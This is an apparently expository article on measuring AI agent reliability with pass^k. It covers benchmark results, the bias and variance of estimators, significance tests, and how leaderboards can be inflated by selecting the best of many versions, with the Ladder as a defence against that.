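The agents still failed most attempts when Shi and colleagues gave them all the documents they needed. The highest pass^1 rose to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5, whose pass^4 was 26.8%. The simulated customer limited scores less than in the shop and airline tasks. It made a critical mistake in only 4 of 194 conversations, so a perfect agent could still reach a pass^4 of about 92% if those mistakes were random.

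### 507 tasks, 20 trials each

ThinkingBox, a benchmark from Microsoft, has far more data on repeated trials. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents its 507 tasks, written for five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's IT support desk and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. In 30 tasks, that model also checks the agent's final message, for example to see whether it revealed confidential information. Li and colleagues tested 18 models and ran each task 20 times. The table shows five of the models.

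| Model | pass^1 | Published pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 trials | Tasks solved in some trials | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, have almost the same pass^1, with a difference well within sampling error. But Astra's pass^20 is 29 points higher, with 95% confidence intervals of 43% to 51% for Astra and 14% to 21% for Kimi K3. Astra resembles agent B from the first section, which solved some tasks every time and never solved the rest. Kimi K3 solved nearly every task at least once, but solved about four in five of them only some of the time.

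A model with a low average can still have a fairly high pass^20 if its successes are concentrated in one kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass^1 of 69% in the shop but only 8% at the car insurer. It solved about as many tasks in all 20 trials as Kimi K3, although its pass^1 was 25 points lower.

The published pass^20 figures are mostly too high. Li and colleagues averaged (c/20)^20 over tasks because the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with a failure in 20 trials, and so can't distinguish between weak models. For a task with a true success rate of 0.9, the correct value is 0.12, but their formula gives 0.26 on average. The unbiased estimates are 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi K3, a slightly larger gap than in the published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 moves just ahead of Kimi K3, with 70 tasks passed in all 20 trials against 68.

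Claude Opus 5's published figure seems to come from the unbiased estimator, since 241 out of 507 is 47.5%. If so, its lead over Astra is about two points when both are calculated the same way, compared with the published 0.6. A smaller k would have avoided the original difficulty. With 20 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^10 gives some credit to any task the agent solved at least ten times.

Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, at 93.9%, compared with 71.0% for Astra. It would be the best choice if a company could let it retry after each failure, but retrying is difficult in this kind of work. In a sample of almost 80,000 failed trials from 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had changed something in the database, so a company that checked only whether the agent had acted and finished would think these trials had succeeded. In 43% of the failures, the agent had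 also made changes it should not have made, such as creating duplicate records, and someone would have to notice and undo these before a second attempt.

### Two models with the same average on audit work

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even closer match on pass^1, in a benchmark without a simulated customer. An auditor checks a company's accounts against evidence such as invoices and bank statements, and records the work in a spreadsheet called a workpaper. Each of the 45 main tasks gives the agent one blank workpaper and a fictional company's files. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion on a list, about ten on average. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models, with eight runs per task.

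| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both have a pass^1 of 0.29. Their pass@8 is also the same, 0.58, which means that each solved 26 of the 45 tasks at least once. GLM-5.2 solved seven of its 26 tasks in all eight runs and averaged fewer than three successes per task on the other 19. Kimi K3 averaged four successes per task on its 26 but solved none of them every time. Its pass^7 of 0.01 implies that it failed exactly once on two to five of them.

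Huang and colleagues ran each model at its default or recommended settings, which meant high reasoning effort for GLM-5.2 and medium for Kimi K3. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it acts. GPT-6 Astra's pass^1 on these tasks was 0.24 at the lowest level, 0.44 at the medium level shown in the table and 0.71 at the highest. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on pass^8 may therefore partly reflect their settings.

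Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.8% of the criteria on average. If each criterion had the same independent chance of failure, a workpaper with ten criteria would pass about 65% of the time, close to the actual 69%, but it would pass eight times in a row only 3% of the time. The model passed eight times in a row on 44% of tasks, so its failures must recur on the same workpapers. The type of workpaper explains much of this pattern. Across all 11 models, the average pass rate was 95% for checking that the list of accounting entries was complete and 4% for accounts receivable, the money that customers owe.

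GPT-6 Astra was one of the most consistent models in ThinkingBox but not here. It solved 34 of the 45 audit tasks at least once but only six in all eight runs. In ThinkingBox it kept about four fifths of its pass^1 even at k = 20, while here it kept less than a third at k = 8. Kimi K3 was inconsistent on both benchmarks. A company can't assume a model that is consistent in customer service will also be consistent in accounting.

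### Differences in how evaluators run the trials

The randomness in a trial also depends on the temperatures the evaluator chooses. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, Barres and colleagues used 0 for both, and Li and colleagues generally used 1 for the agent and 0.3 for the customer. A model would probably look more consistent under Barres and colleagues' settings, even if its average success rate were the same. Pass^k scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even when the tasks are similar and k is equal.

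Technical faults also affect scores. Huang and colleagues repeated the runs, under 1% of the total, that failed because of problems such as a lost connection to the model. Li and colleagues counted such runs as failures. They don't give the overall rate of these faults, but if 1% of trials failed this way, an otherwise perfect agent would score 99% on pass^1 and only 82% on pass^20. Whether to count these runs depends on what the score is for. A customer doesn't care why an agent failed, but a developer comparing models needs to separate the model's mistakes from the hosting company's.

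### Which score decides the ranking

Most of these benchmarks treat pass^k as a secondary metric. Yao and colleagues compared agents mainly by pass^1 and used pass^k to show how reliability declined. Shi and colleagues list pass^k as their success metric, but their main table reports only pass^1. The ThinkingBox leaderboard uses pass^1, and FinancialAuditBench's main table ranks models by average pass rate. CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, is an exception because its challenge ranks entries by pass^3.

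Cost is one likely reason. Running all 45 audit tasks once with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $150, so the eight runs needed for pass^8 cost about $1,200. But the price per trial varies a lot. A τ-bench shop conversation cost about 61 cents with GPT-4o in 2024, and a τ²-bench conversation cost about 15 cents with GPT-4.1 a year later.

Ranking by pass^k would have kept the same winners in ThinkingBox and FinancialAuditBench but changed the order below first place. In ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra would have risen from fifth to second. In FinancialAuditBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest pass^1 of the 11 models but tied for third on pass^8 with Grok 4.6, whose pass^1 was 0.47. Each solved eight of the 45 tasks in every run. Because the main rankings use pass^1, a developer who improves only pass^k gains no places, so these benchmarks provide little evidence of how reliable pass^k remains when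 developers compete on it.

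## How stable pass^k scores and rankings are

A leaderboard that ranked agents by pass^k would need scores that change little across repeated evaluations, but luck in individual trials affects pass^8 much more than pass^1.

### Overlapping sets of trials

Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the execution noise in pass^k. For a task with success rate p and n independent trials, the variance of the unbiased estimate is

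variance = sum over r from 1 to k of { w(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)) },

where w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k).

The formula has this form because the estimate, which is the share of all sets of k trials that contain no failures, uses each trial in many sets. The weight w(r) is the chance that two sets picked at random share exactly r trials. Together, those two sets contain 2k − r different trials, so the probability that neither contains a failure is p^(2k − r). If they shared no trials, it would be p^(2k). The difference between these two probabilities measures how strongly the sets tend to succeed or fail together.

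With three trials and k = 2, for example, there are three possible pairs of trials. Two pairs picked at random are identical a third of the time and otherwise share one trial. At a success rate of 0.9, the variance is 1/3 × (0.81 − 0.656) + 2/3 × (0.729 − 0.656), or about 0.10, which gives a standard error of 0.32 for a single task.

Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.9 on each of 50 tasks, and an evaluator runs each task eight times. Each task has only one set of eight trials, so it contributes either 1 or 0 to pass^8. With these 400 runs, the standard error is 1.5 points for pass^1 and 7.0 points for pass^8. With 20 trials per task, there are 125,970 possible sets of eight, and two sets share an average of about three trials. The standard errors fall to 0.95 points for pass^1 and 3.9 points for pass^8.

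Pass^8 is much better for ranking agents than these figures suggest, because real differences between agents are also larger on pass^8. If a second agent solves each task 92% of the time, it leads the first by 2 points on pass^1 and by 8.3 points on pass^8. The table shows how often execution noise would put the two agents in the wrong order.

| | 8 trials per task | 20 trials per task |
|---|---|---|
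| Standard error of pass^1 (first agent) | 1.5 points | 0.95 points |
| Standard error of pass^8 (first agent) | 7.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Wrong order by pass^1 | 16% | 6% |
| Wrong order by pass^8 | 20% | 7% |

Pass^8 is slightly worse at detecting a uniform improvement like this one, though it can still separate agents with the same pass^1.

The execution noise also depends on how good the agent is. With 50 tasks and eight trials each, the standard error of pass^8 is 0.9 points if the agent's success rate is 0.5 on every task, 7.0 points if it is 0.9, and 3.8 points if it is 0.99. The standard error peaks at a success rate of about 0.92, where the chance of passing all eight trials is one half. Pass^8 is therefore hardest to measure for agents that usually succeed but aren't yet dependable, and companies are most likely to be deciding about agents like these.

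Running exactly k trials is an inefficient way to estimate pass^k. CAR-bench, which ranks agents by pass^3, uses only three trials per task. Five trials would give ten sets of three per task and reduce the execution noise by about a quarter at a success rate of 0.9.

### The cost of a simpler estimate

The plug-in formula (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n trials, overestimates pass^k on average. Milletarì and Kundu show that it amounts to drawing k trials with replacement, so the same success can count several times. Li and colleagues used this formula for most of their pass^20 figures.

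In the example with 50 tasks, the true pass^8 is 0.43. The plug-in estimate averages 0.58 with eight trials per task and 0.49 with 20. With eight trials, its standard error is 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for the unbiased estimate, but the standard error doesn't include the bias. Adding tasks makes the bias harder to notice, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. With 5,000 such tasks and eight trials per task, an evaluator would report 0.58 with a standard error of half a point.

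The bias also affects comparisons between agents. It is zero for tasks that an agent always or never solves, so it raises scores most for inconsistent agents, the ones pass^k is supposed to identify.

Neither formula gives much information about a single task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for individual success rates. Unlike the usual interval, it does not shrink to zero width when every trial succeeds. In the paper's simulations with three trials, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval. For a task with eight successes in eight trials, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.68 to 1. Raising both ends to the eighth power gives a range from 0.04 to 1 for the chance that eight more trials all succeed.

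*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) criticises pass@k for rankings that are often unstable when there are few trials, and proposes a Bayesian method instead. A Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about which success rates are plausible and updates it with the results. If all rates from 0 to 1 were assumed equally plausible, an agent with eight successes out of eight would have a 53% chance of eight more. That chance would be higher if the evaluator already knew that agents tend to solve a task either always or never. The starting assumption matters a lot with so few trials, so evaluators who use different ones could disagree about the same results.

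### More trials or more tasks

Execution noise is the only concern for someone who wants to know how an agent performs on the benchmark's own tasks. Most people want to know about similar tasks outside the benchmark, and then task-sampling noise matters too. For pass^1, Milletarì and Kundu add the two together:

variance = (variance of p across tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × n),

where M is the number of tasks. More trials reduce only the second term.

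The simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, described in the first section, drew success rates evenly from between 0 and 1. For this design, the formula gives an expected standard error of 0.068, which unlimited trials per task would lower only to 0.065. Using the same 400 runs for 40 tasks with ten trials each would lower it to 0.050. With 400 different tasks and one trial each, it would be 0.025, the same figure the simulation gave for 20 tasks when all 400 results were wrongly treated as independent.

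That last design can't measure pass^8, which needs at least eight trials per task. When an evaluator runs exactly k trials per task, each task scores 1 or 0, so the standard error of a pass^k score s is √(s(1 − s)/M), which includes both kinds of noise. The execution part of the variance is (pass^k − pass^2k)/M, because a task with success rate p contributes p^k − p^(2k).

The audit benchmark from the last section reports enough values of k to separate the two parts of the variance. Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass^4 of 0.50 and a pass^8 of 0.44 on 45 tasks. With four trials per task, the standard error of its pass^4 would be 7.5 points. Unlimited trials would reduce that only to 6.5 points, because about three quarters of the four-trial variance comes from having only 45 tasks.

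For a fixed number of runs, the best split between tasks and trials depends on whether execution noise or variation in task difficulty is larger. In the example where every task has a success rate of 0.9, 1,000 runs give an execution error for pass^8 of 3.9 points with 50 tasks and 20 trials each, and 4.4 points with 125 tasks and eight trials each. Extra trials on the same task reduce the error more here because they create many more sets of eight. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and if they vary a lot, the design with 125 tasks is better. Milletarì and Kundu note that their formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger population. Neither design corrects for tasks that are unrepresentative of the work an agent will do.

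### Ten runs of the same coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured execution noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. The experiment combined three models, two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 attempts in total.

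The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported any score within that gap. The gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is easier to interpret. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so all of this variation is execution noise.

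If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a developer would need nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36 runs of each.

Pass^5 was much lower than pass^1 for some of these agents. DeepSWE-preview, for example, had a pass^1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With five runs, the standard error of its pass^1 would be about 0.7 points, and the formula for exactly k trials gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points for its pass^5. Execution noise on the 500 tasks is therefore too small to explain the gap.

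Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation can still change which token is most likely. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

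Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, combined temperature 0 with software that removes one source of these numerical differences. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three still had a lower pass^3 than pass^1, so they solved some tasks in only one or two of three attempts. An evaluator's choice of these settings can therefore change a model's score by more than the gap between two models.

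### Conditions that several trials share

The variance formula assumes that trials of a task are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) considers trials that share a condition, such as the wording of a prompt or the state of a cache. If p depends on that condition, pass^k is the average of p^k over the conditions, which is at least as high as the kth power of the average p.

Suppose an otherwise perfect agent fails every task on one day in ten because of a fault at the company that hosts it. If an evaluator runs all eight trials on a single day, pass^8 is 1 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.90. If each trial takes place on a different day, pass^8 averages 0.43. The single-day score is a poor guide for a company whose customers arrive on different days. Its standard error would also be far too small, because the fault affects every task at once and adding tasks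 doesn't average it out.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They compared three runs in an unchanged desktop environment with another three, two of which had cosmetic changes that didn't affect the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, partly because the changed environments were harder, since pass^1 also fell, from 70.2% to 67.5%. Kimi 2.5's scores on both measures hardly changed.

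### Comparing agents on the same tasks

A paired comparison looks at the difference between two agents on each task, which cancels out much of the task-sampling noise.

Milletarì and Kundu compare two versions of Qwen-3.8-27b, an open-weight model, on ThinkingBox. Further training raised pass^1 on the 98 shop tasks from 64.0% to 67.9%. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 3.9-point gain would have a standard error of 5.9 points if the two versions had attempted unrelated tasks. The paper gives a paired standard error of only 0.8 points, which seems to cover only execution noise, since 20 trials per task would produce about that much. The gain is therefore strong evidence that the new version is better on these 98 tasks, but weaker evidence that it is better on other shop tasks, especially as it scored lower on 16 of the 98.

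For pass^k, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent solves in every trial, and c the number that only the second does. The test ignores all other tasks and computes

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the agents are equally reliable, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

One can apply this test to some of the audit scores without seeing the results for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of the 45 tasks in all eight runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved eight. If no task was in both groups, b is 20 and c is 8, and the result is 5.1. Any overlap would make the result larger, so the lead is significant either way. GLM-5.2 solved seven tasks every time and Kimi K3 solved none, which gives a result of 7. This lead is also significant under an exact calculation, because all seven disagreements would favour the same agent by chance only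 once in 64 times.

The order of several other models is much less certain. GPT-6 Astra solved six tasks every time, GLM-5.2 seven, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 eight each. A ranking by pass^8 would still order them by these counts, but no pair among the four differs significantly, because even a difference of two tasks gives a test result of at most 2, no matter how many solved tasks the two models have in common.

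McNemar's test can miss an improvement that stops short of perfect consistency, such as an agent going from one success in three trials to two. So Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks changes in the number of successes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. When they rewrote ambiguous instructions for Kimi 2.5, it solved nine more tasks in all three runs, which was not a significant improvement. But its average number of successes per task rose by 0.14, which was significant. A significant Wilcoxon result doesn't mean that pass^3 has improved, however.

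### Error bars from resampling

A bootstrap interval for a whole benchmark depends on what the evaluator resamples. DigiWorld, a benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built from 15 phone apps, has task templates for each app. Each template comes in versions with different data and screen designs, and the agent attempts each version several times. In their simulation, resampling only the repeated attempts gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the versions as well raised this to 56%, and adding the task templates raised it to 95%.

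Resampling individual trials within each task centres a bootstrap interval for pass^k too high. Suppose an agent succeeds in seven of eight trials, so the task contributes 0 to the unbiased estimate of pass^8. If the evaluator resamples eight trials with replacement, 34% of the new samples omit the failure and score 1. The task's resampled scores therefore average about 0.34, which is the plug-in estimate (7/8)^8, instead of 0. Resampling whole tasks and keeping each task's trials together avoids this bias and still captures variation between tasks and between trials.

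*Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied this kind of bootstrap to average scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It compared all 325 pairs of agents and corrected for the number of comparisons, since testing that many pairs at the 5% level would produce about 16 false differences if all the agents were equal. About 23% of the pairs were statistically indistinguishable. Treating the 52,104 trials as independent would have made the intervals half as wide. The agents were fairly consistent across trials, so the main limit on precision was the number of tasks.

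The post calls those pairs "statistically equivalent", which is too strong, because a test can miss a real difference when there are few tasks. The result still suggests that a leaderboard can rank most pairs of agents correctly even if many neighbouring positions are uncertain.

### Faulty simulators and faulty tasks

Repeating trials doesn't correct faults in the benchmark. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made critical mistakes in 12% of τ²-bench's shop conversations. If these mistakes were independent across trials, they would limit a perfect agent's pass^8 to 0.36.

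At the opposite extreme, the customer always makes a mistake on 12% of the tasks and never on the others. A perfect agent would then score 0.88 on both pass^1 and pass^8. If the errors were confined to half of the tasks and occurred in 24% of trials on those, the agent would score 0.56 on pass^8. However large k is, the drop in score from these errors can't exceed the share of tasks on which they occur.

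The 12% figure comes from six mistakes in 50 conversations, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 24%. If mistakes are independent, this interval puts the highest possible pass^8 between 0.11 and 0.63. An audit that is good enough for interpreting pass^1 can therefore leave this limit very uncertain. To find out whether mistakes recur on the same tasks, the reviewers would need to check several conversations per task.

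Simulator mistakes may also affect some agents more than others. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, reviewed conversations from the original τ-bench and found that the simulated customer usually departed from its instructions late in the conversation. An agent that asks more questions gives the customer more chances to do this. Any resulting loss in score is reasonable if a real customer would also get confused, but otherwise it penalises thorough agents for a weakness in the simulator.

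Mishra and colleagues also found tasks with wrong reference answers. A correct agent fails such a task every time, which lowers pass^1 and pass^k by the same amount. When they removed these tasks and those with faulty customer instructions, all the methods they tested scored higher. Their own method, IRMA, adds reminders of the relevant rules and tools to an agent's input. Its pass^5 lead over ordinary tool use, with GPT-4o as the model for both, grew from 10 to 16.1 points, although elsewhere the paper gives the lead on the full set of tasks as about 12.7.

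They take the wider lead as evidence that IRMA copes better with faulty tasks. But the lead would also widen if both agents did equally badly on the faulty tasks, because including those tasks shrinks the gap between their average scores. A lead of 10 points would grow to 16.1 if the removed tasks made up about 38% of the total and neither method had an advantage on them. In that case, including the faulty tasks would have shrunk the lead without changing the ranking.

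Removing faulty tasks also leaves fewer tasks, which increases task-sampling noise. Correcting the faulty ones would be better, but old and new scores would then be comparable only if someone reran the older agents.

### Separating two close agents

The number of tasks a leaderboard needs to distinguish two agents depends on how often exactly one of them solves a task in all eight trials. If this happens on a share d of tasks and the agents' true pass^8 scores differ by g, the leaderboard needs about 7.85 × d / g² tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result in McNemar's test. The table assumes d = 0.2.

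| True gap in pass^8 | Tasks needed | Runs per agent, with eight trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 630 | 5,000 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 31,000 |

A 20% disagreement between two agents is plausible, since even one agent's results would differ between two sets of trials. For pass^k, the expected share of tasks with different results is 2 × (pass^k − pass^2k), which is 12% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the audit tasks at k = 4. The share would usually be higher for two different agents.

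ThinkingBox has 507 tasks, the closest to these numbers of any benchmark in the last section. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of them in all 20 trials, and GPT-6 Astra solved 231. This ten-task lead is significant only if their results differed on 26 tasks or fewer. That is very unlikely for models from different companies whose average success rates differ by eight points, so ThinkingBox probably can't show which of the two has the higher pass^20.

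Doing 5,000 runs would cost about $750 at the price of a τ²-bench conversation with GPT-4.1, or $17,000 at the price of an audit task with Claude Opus 5.5. Writing 630 good tasks might well cost more than running them. A leaderboard could add trials instead if its only purpose were to compare agents on its existing tasks. But with 50 tasks and success rates near 0.9, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 170 trials per task, or 8,500 runs per agent.

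The leaderboard would also have to publish how many times each agent succeeded on each task. Readers usually can't tell whether a small lead is significant without knowing how many tasks the two agents got different results on, and pass^8 scores alone don't show that.

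## Overfitting and gaming of reliability scores

The error calculations in the last section assume that a developer tests an agent once and reports the result. On a competitive leaderboard, developers often test many versions and report the best one. They can also raise a score in ways that don't make the agent more dependable.

### Reporting the best of ten versions

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of an agent and publishes the highest score. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. In the last section's example, with 50 tasks, a success rate of 0.9 on each and eight trials per task, the standard error was 1.5 points for pass^1 and 7.0 points for pass^8. Picking the best of ten would raise the reported pass^1 from 90% to about 92.3%, and the reported pass^8 from 43% to about 54%.

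An 11-point gain in pass^8 looks much worse than a 2-point gain in pass^1, but pass^8 also responds more to real improvements. An agent with a true pass^8 of 54% would succeed in about 92.6% of trials. When both scores are converted to success rates, the inflated pass^8 overstates the agent's performance by 2.6 points and the inflated pass^1 by 2.3, so the two metrics are about equally easy to inflate. The practical danger is that readers used to averages will assume an 11-point gain must be real.

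Developers can game worst-seed scores in a similar way. In the first section's example, the lowest of five training runs was about 12 points below the mean. If a developer repeated the five-run experiment ten times and reported the highest of the ten minimums, the score would be only about 2 points below the mean, even though the training method is the same.

In these examples, all the inflation comes from chance variation between runs, so rerunning the winning version would remove it. But if a version scores well because it happens to suit these 50 tasks, it will do well on them again, and only new tasks would show that it is no better than the others. This second kind of inflation is usually limited because versions of one agent tend to fail on the same tasks.

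Picking the best of several model versions also inflates worst-group accuracy. On the smallest group in CivilComments, accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, but any two versions of a model that disagree on only 10% of the comments share most of that error. The part they don't share is about 1 point, so picking the best of ten versions would add about 1.5 points to measured accuracy on that group.

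### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the public votes for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories during the same period.

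They also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an error margin of about 20 points in either direction. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With 27 identical models, the best score would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

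Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so some of the benefit of choosing among them may have been real. In another test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and the first may have been better at what Arena voters like. The simulations in the paper also mix real differences with luck. Their results are hard to use anyway, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

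The Arena case shows that large companies will test dozens of versions when the rules let them, though it is not direct evidence about a tail metric, because Arena scores summarise wins and losses over many votes. Developers can do the same with most agent benchmarks without permission, because the tasks are public and they can run the tests themselves.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on a fixed amount of data while raising the share that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Because the model had improved at answering Arena questions, neither more trials nor fresh questions of the same kind would have shown how narrow the gain was.

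### The Ladder

A developer who gets a score after every submission can also use the scores to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in *The Ladder*, using Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests. Kaggle keeps the correct labels secret but shows competitors each submission's score on part of the test set, then ranks them at the end on the other part.

One attack on a public leaderboard requires no knowledge of the problem. The competitor submits random guesses at a set of yes-or-no labels, keeps every submission that scores above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 400 random submissions, the combined answer would score about 57% on the public leaderboard but still 50% on the other labels.

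The Ladder prevents this by giving competitors less information. The organiser picks a margin, and for each new submission the leaderboard follows these steps:

1. Compute the score on the secret labels.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Competitors can no longer learn from small random differences. With n labels and k submissions, the attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even thousands of submissions add little. A second version automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, calculated item by item.

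Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, but there had been little overfitting to prevent. The protection weakens if a competitor uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

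### Adapting it to tail metrics

The Ladder's guarantee assumes the score is an average over independent items, each worth between 0 and 1. Pass^k meets this condition if the organiser uses the unbiased estimator, with each task as one item, so extra trials don't add items. Benchmarks usually have few tasks, which makes the guarantee weak. For ten submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of more than 80 points with 50 tasks, about 37 points with ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, and about 14 points with 10,000.

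These are worst-case limits, and the automatic version is more useful in practice. In the example with 50 tasks and a success rate of 0.9, its margin for pass^8 would be about 10 points. An agent would have to improve from 0.90 to about 0.92 on every task to raise its expected score by that much. The Ladder is much less effective at preventing lucky scores than at preventing people from learning the answers through the leaderboard. If a developer submitted ten equally good versions in turn, the published score would still be about 1.1 standard errors too high on average, which is 8 points, compared with 11 without the Ladder.

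Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several averages, so the original proof doesn't cover it directly. One can extend the proof by requiring every group's accuracy to be close to its true value. The sample size n is then the size of the smallest group (520 comments for CivilComments) instead of the whole test set, and the allowed chance of error has to cover all the groups. The automatic margin would also need to change, because two models may have different worst groups, and the organiser can't compare them item by item on different comments.

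In either case, the organiser has to keep the tasks secret and run the agents itself, because a developer who has the tasks can calculate an exact score privately, whatever the leaderboard shows.

### Reused test sets caused little overfitting of averages

Thousands of researchers had tuned models on the same few popular test sets, which gave good reason to expect severe overfitting. To check for it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

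The newest models generally lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. If tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. For ImageNet, the figure was about 1.1 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that reuse of the test set was an unlikely cause.

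*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle usually splits its test sets at random, so the two parts should be about equally hard, and a submission that had overfitted should score better on the public part, whose scores competitors had seen. The two scores were usually very close, even in contests with tens of thousands of submissions. Among the best entries, any overfitting typically raised public accuracy by less than one percentage point.

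Blum and Hardt had suggested that results like these could arise because researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are already following something like the Ladder. Overfitting does occur elsewhere, though. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for good training settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them, which implies some in the other 40%.

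This good news may not apply to tail metrics, for several reasons. Roelofs and colleagues studied only contests that used averages or similar overall scores, such as accuracy and logistic loss. Among the contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had a faulty split, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and the last had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people, which resembles an agent benchmark with many trials of a few tasks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes test sets of at least that size as typical in machine learning, but ThinkingBox has only 507 tasks.

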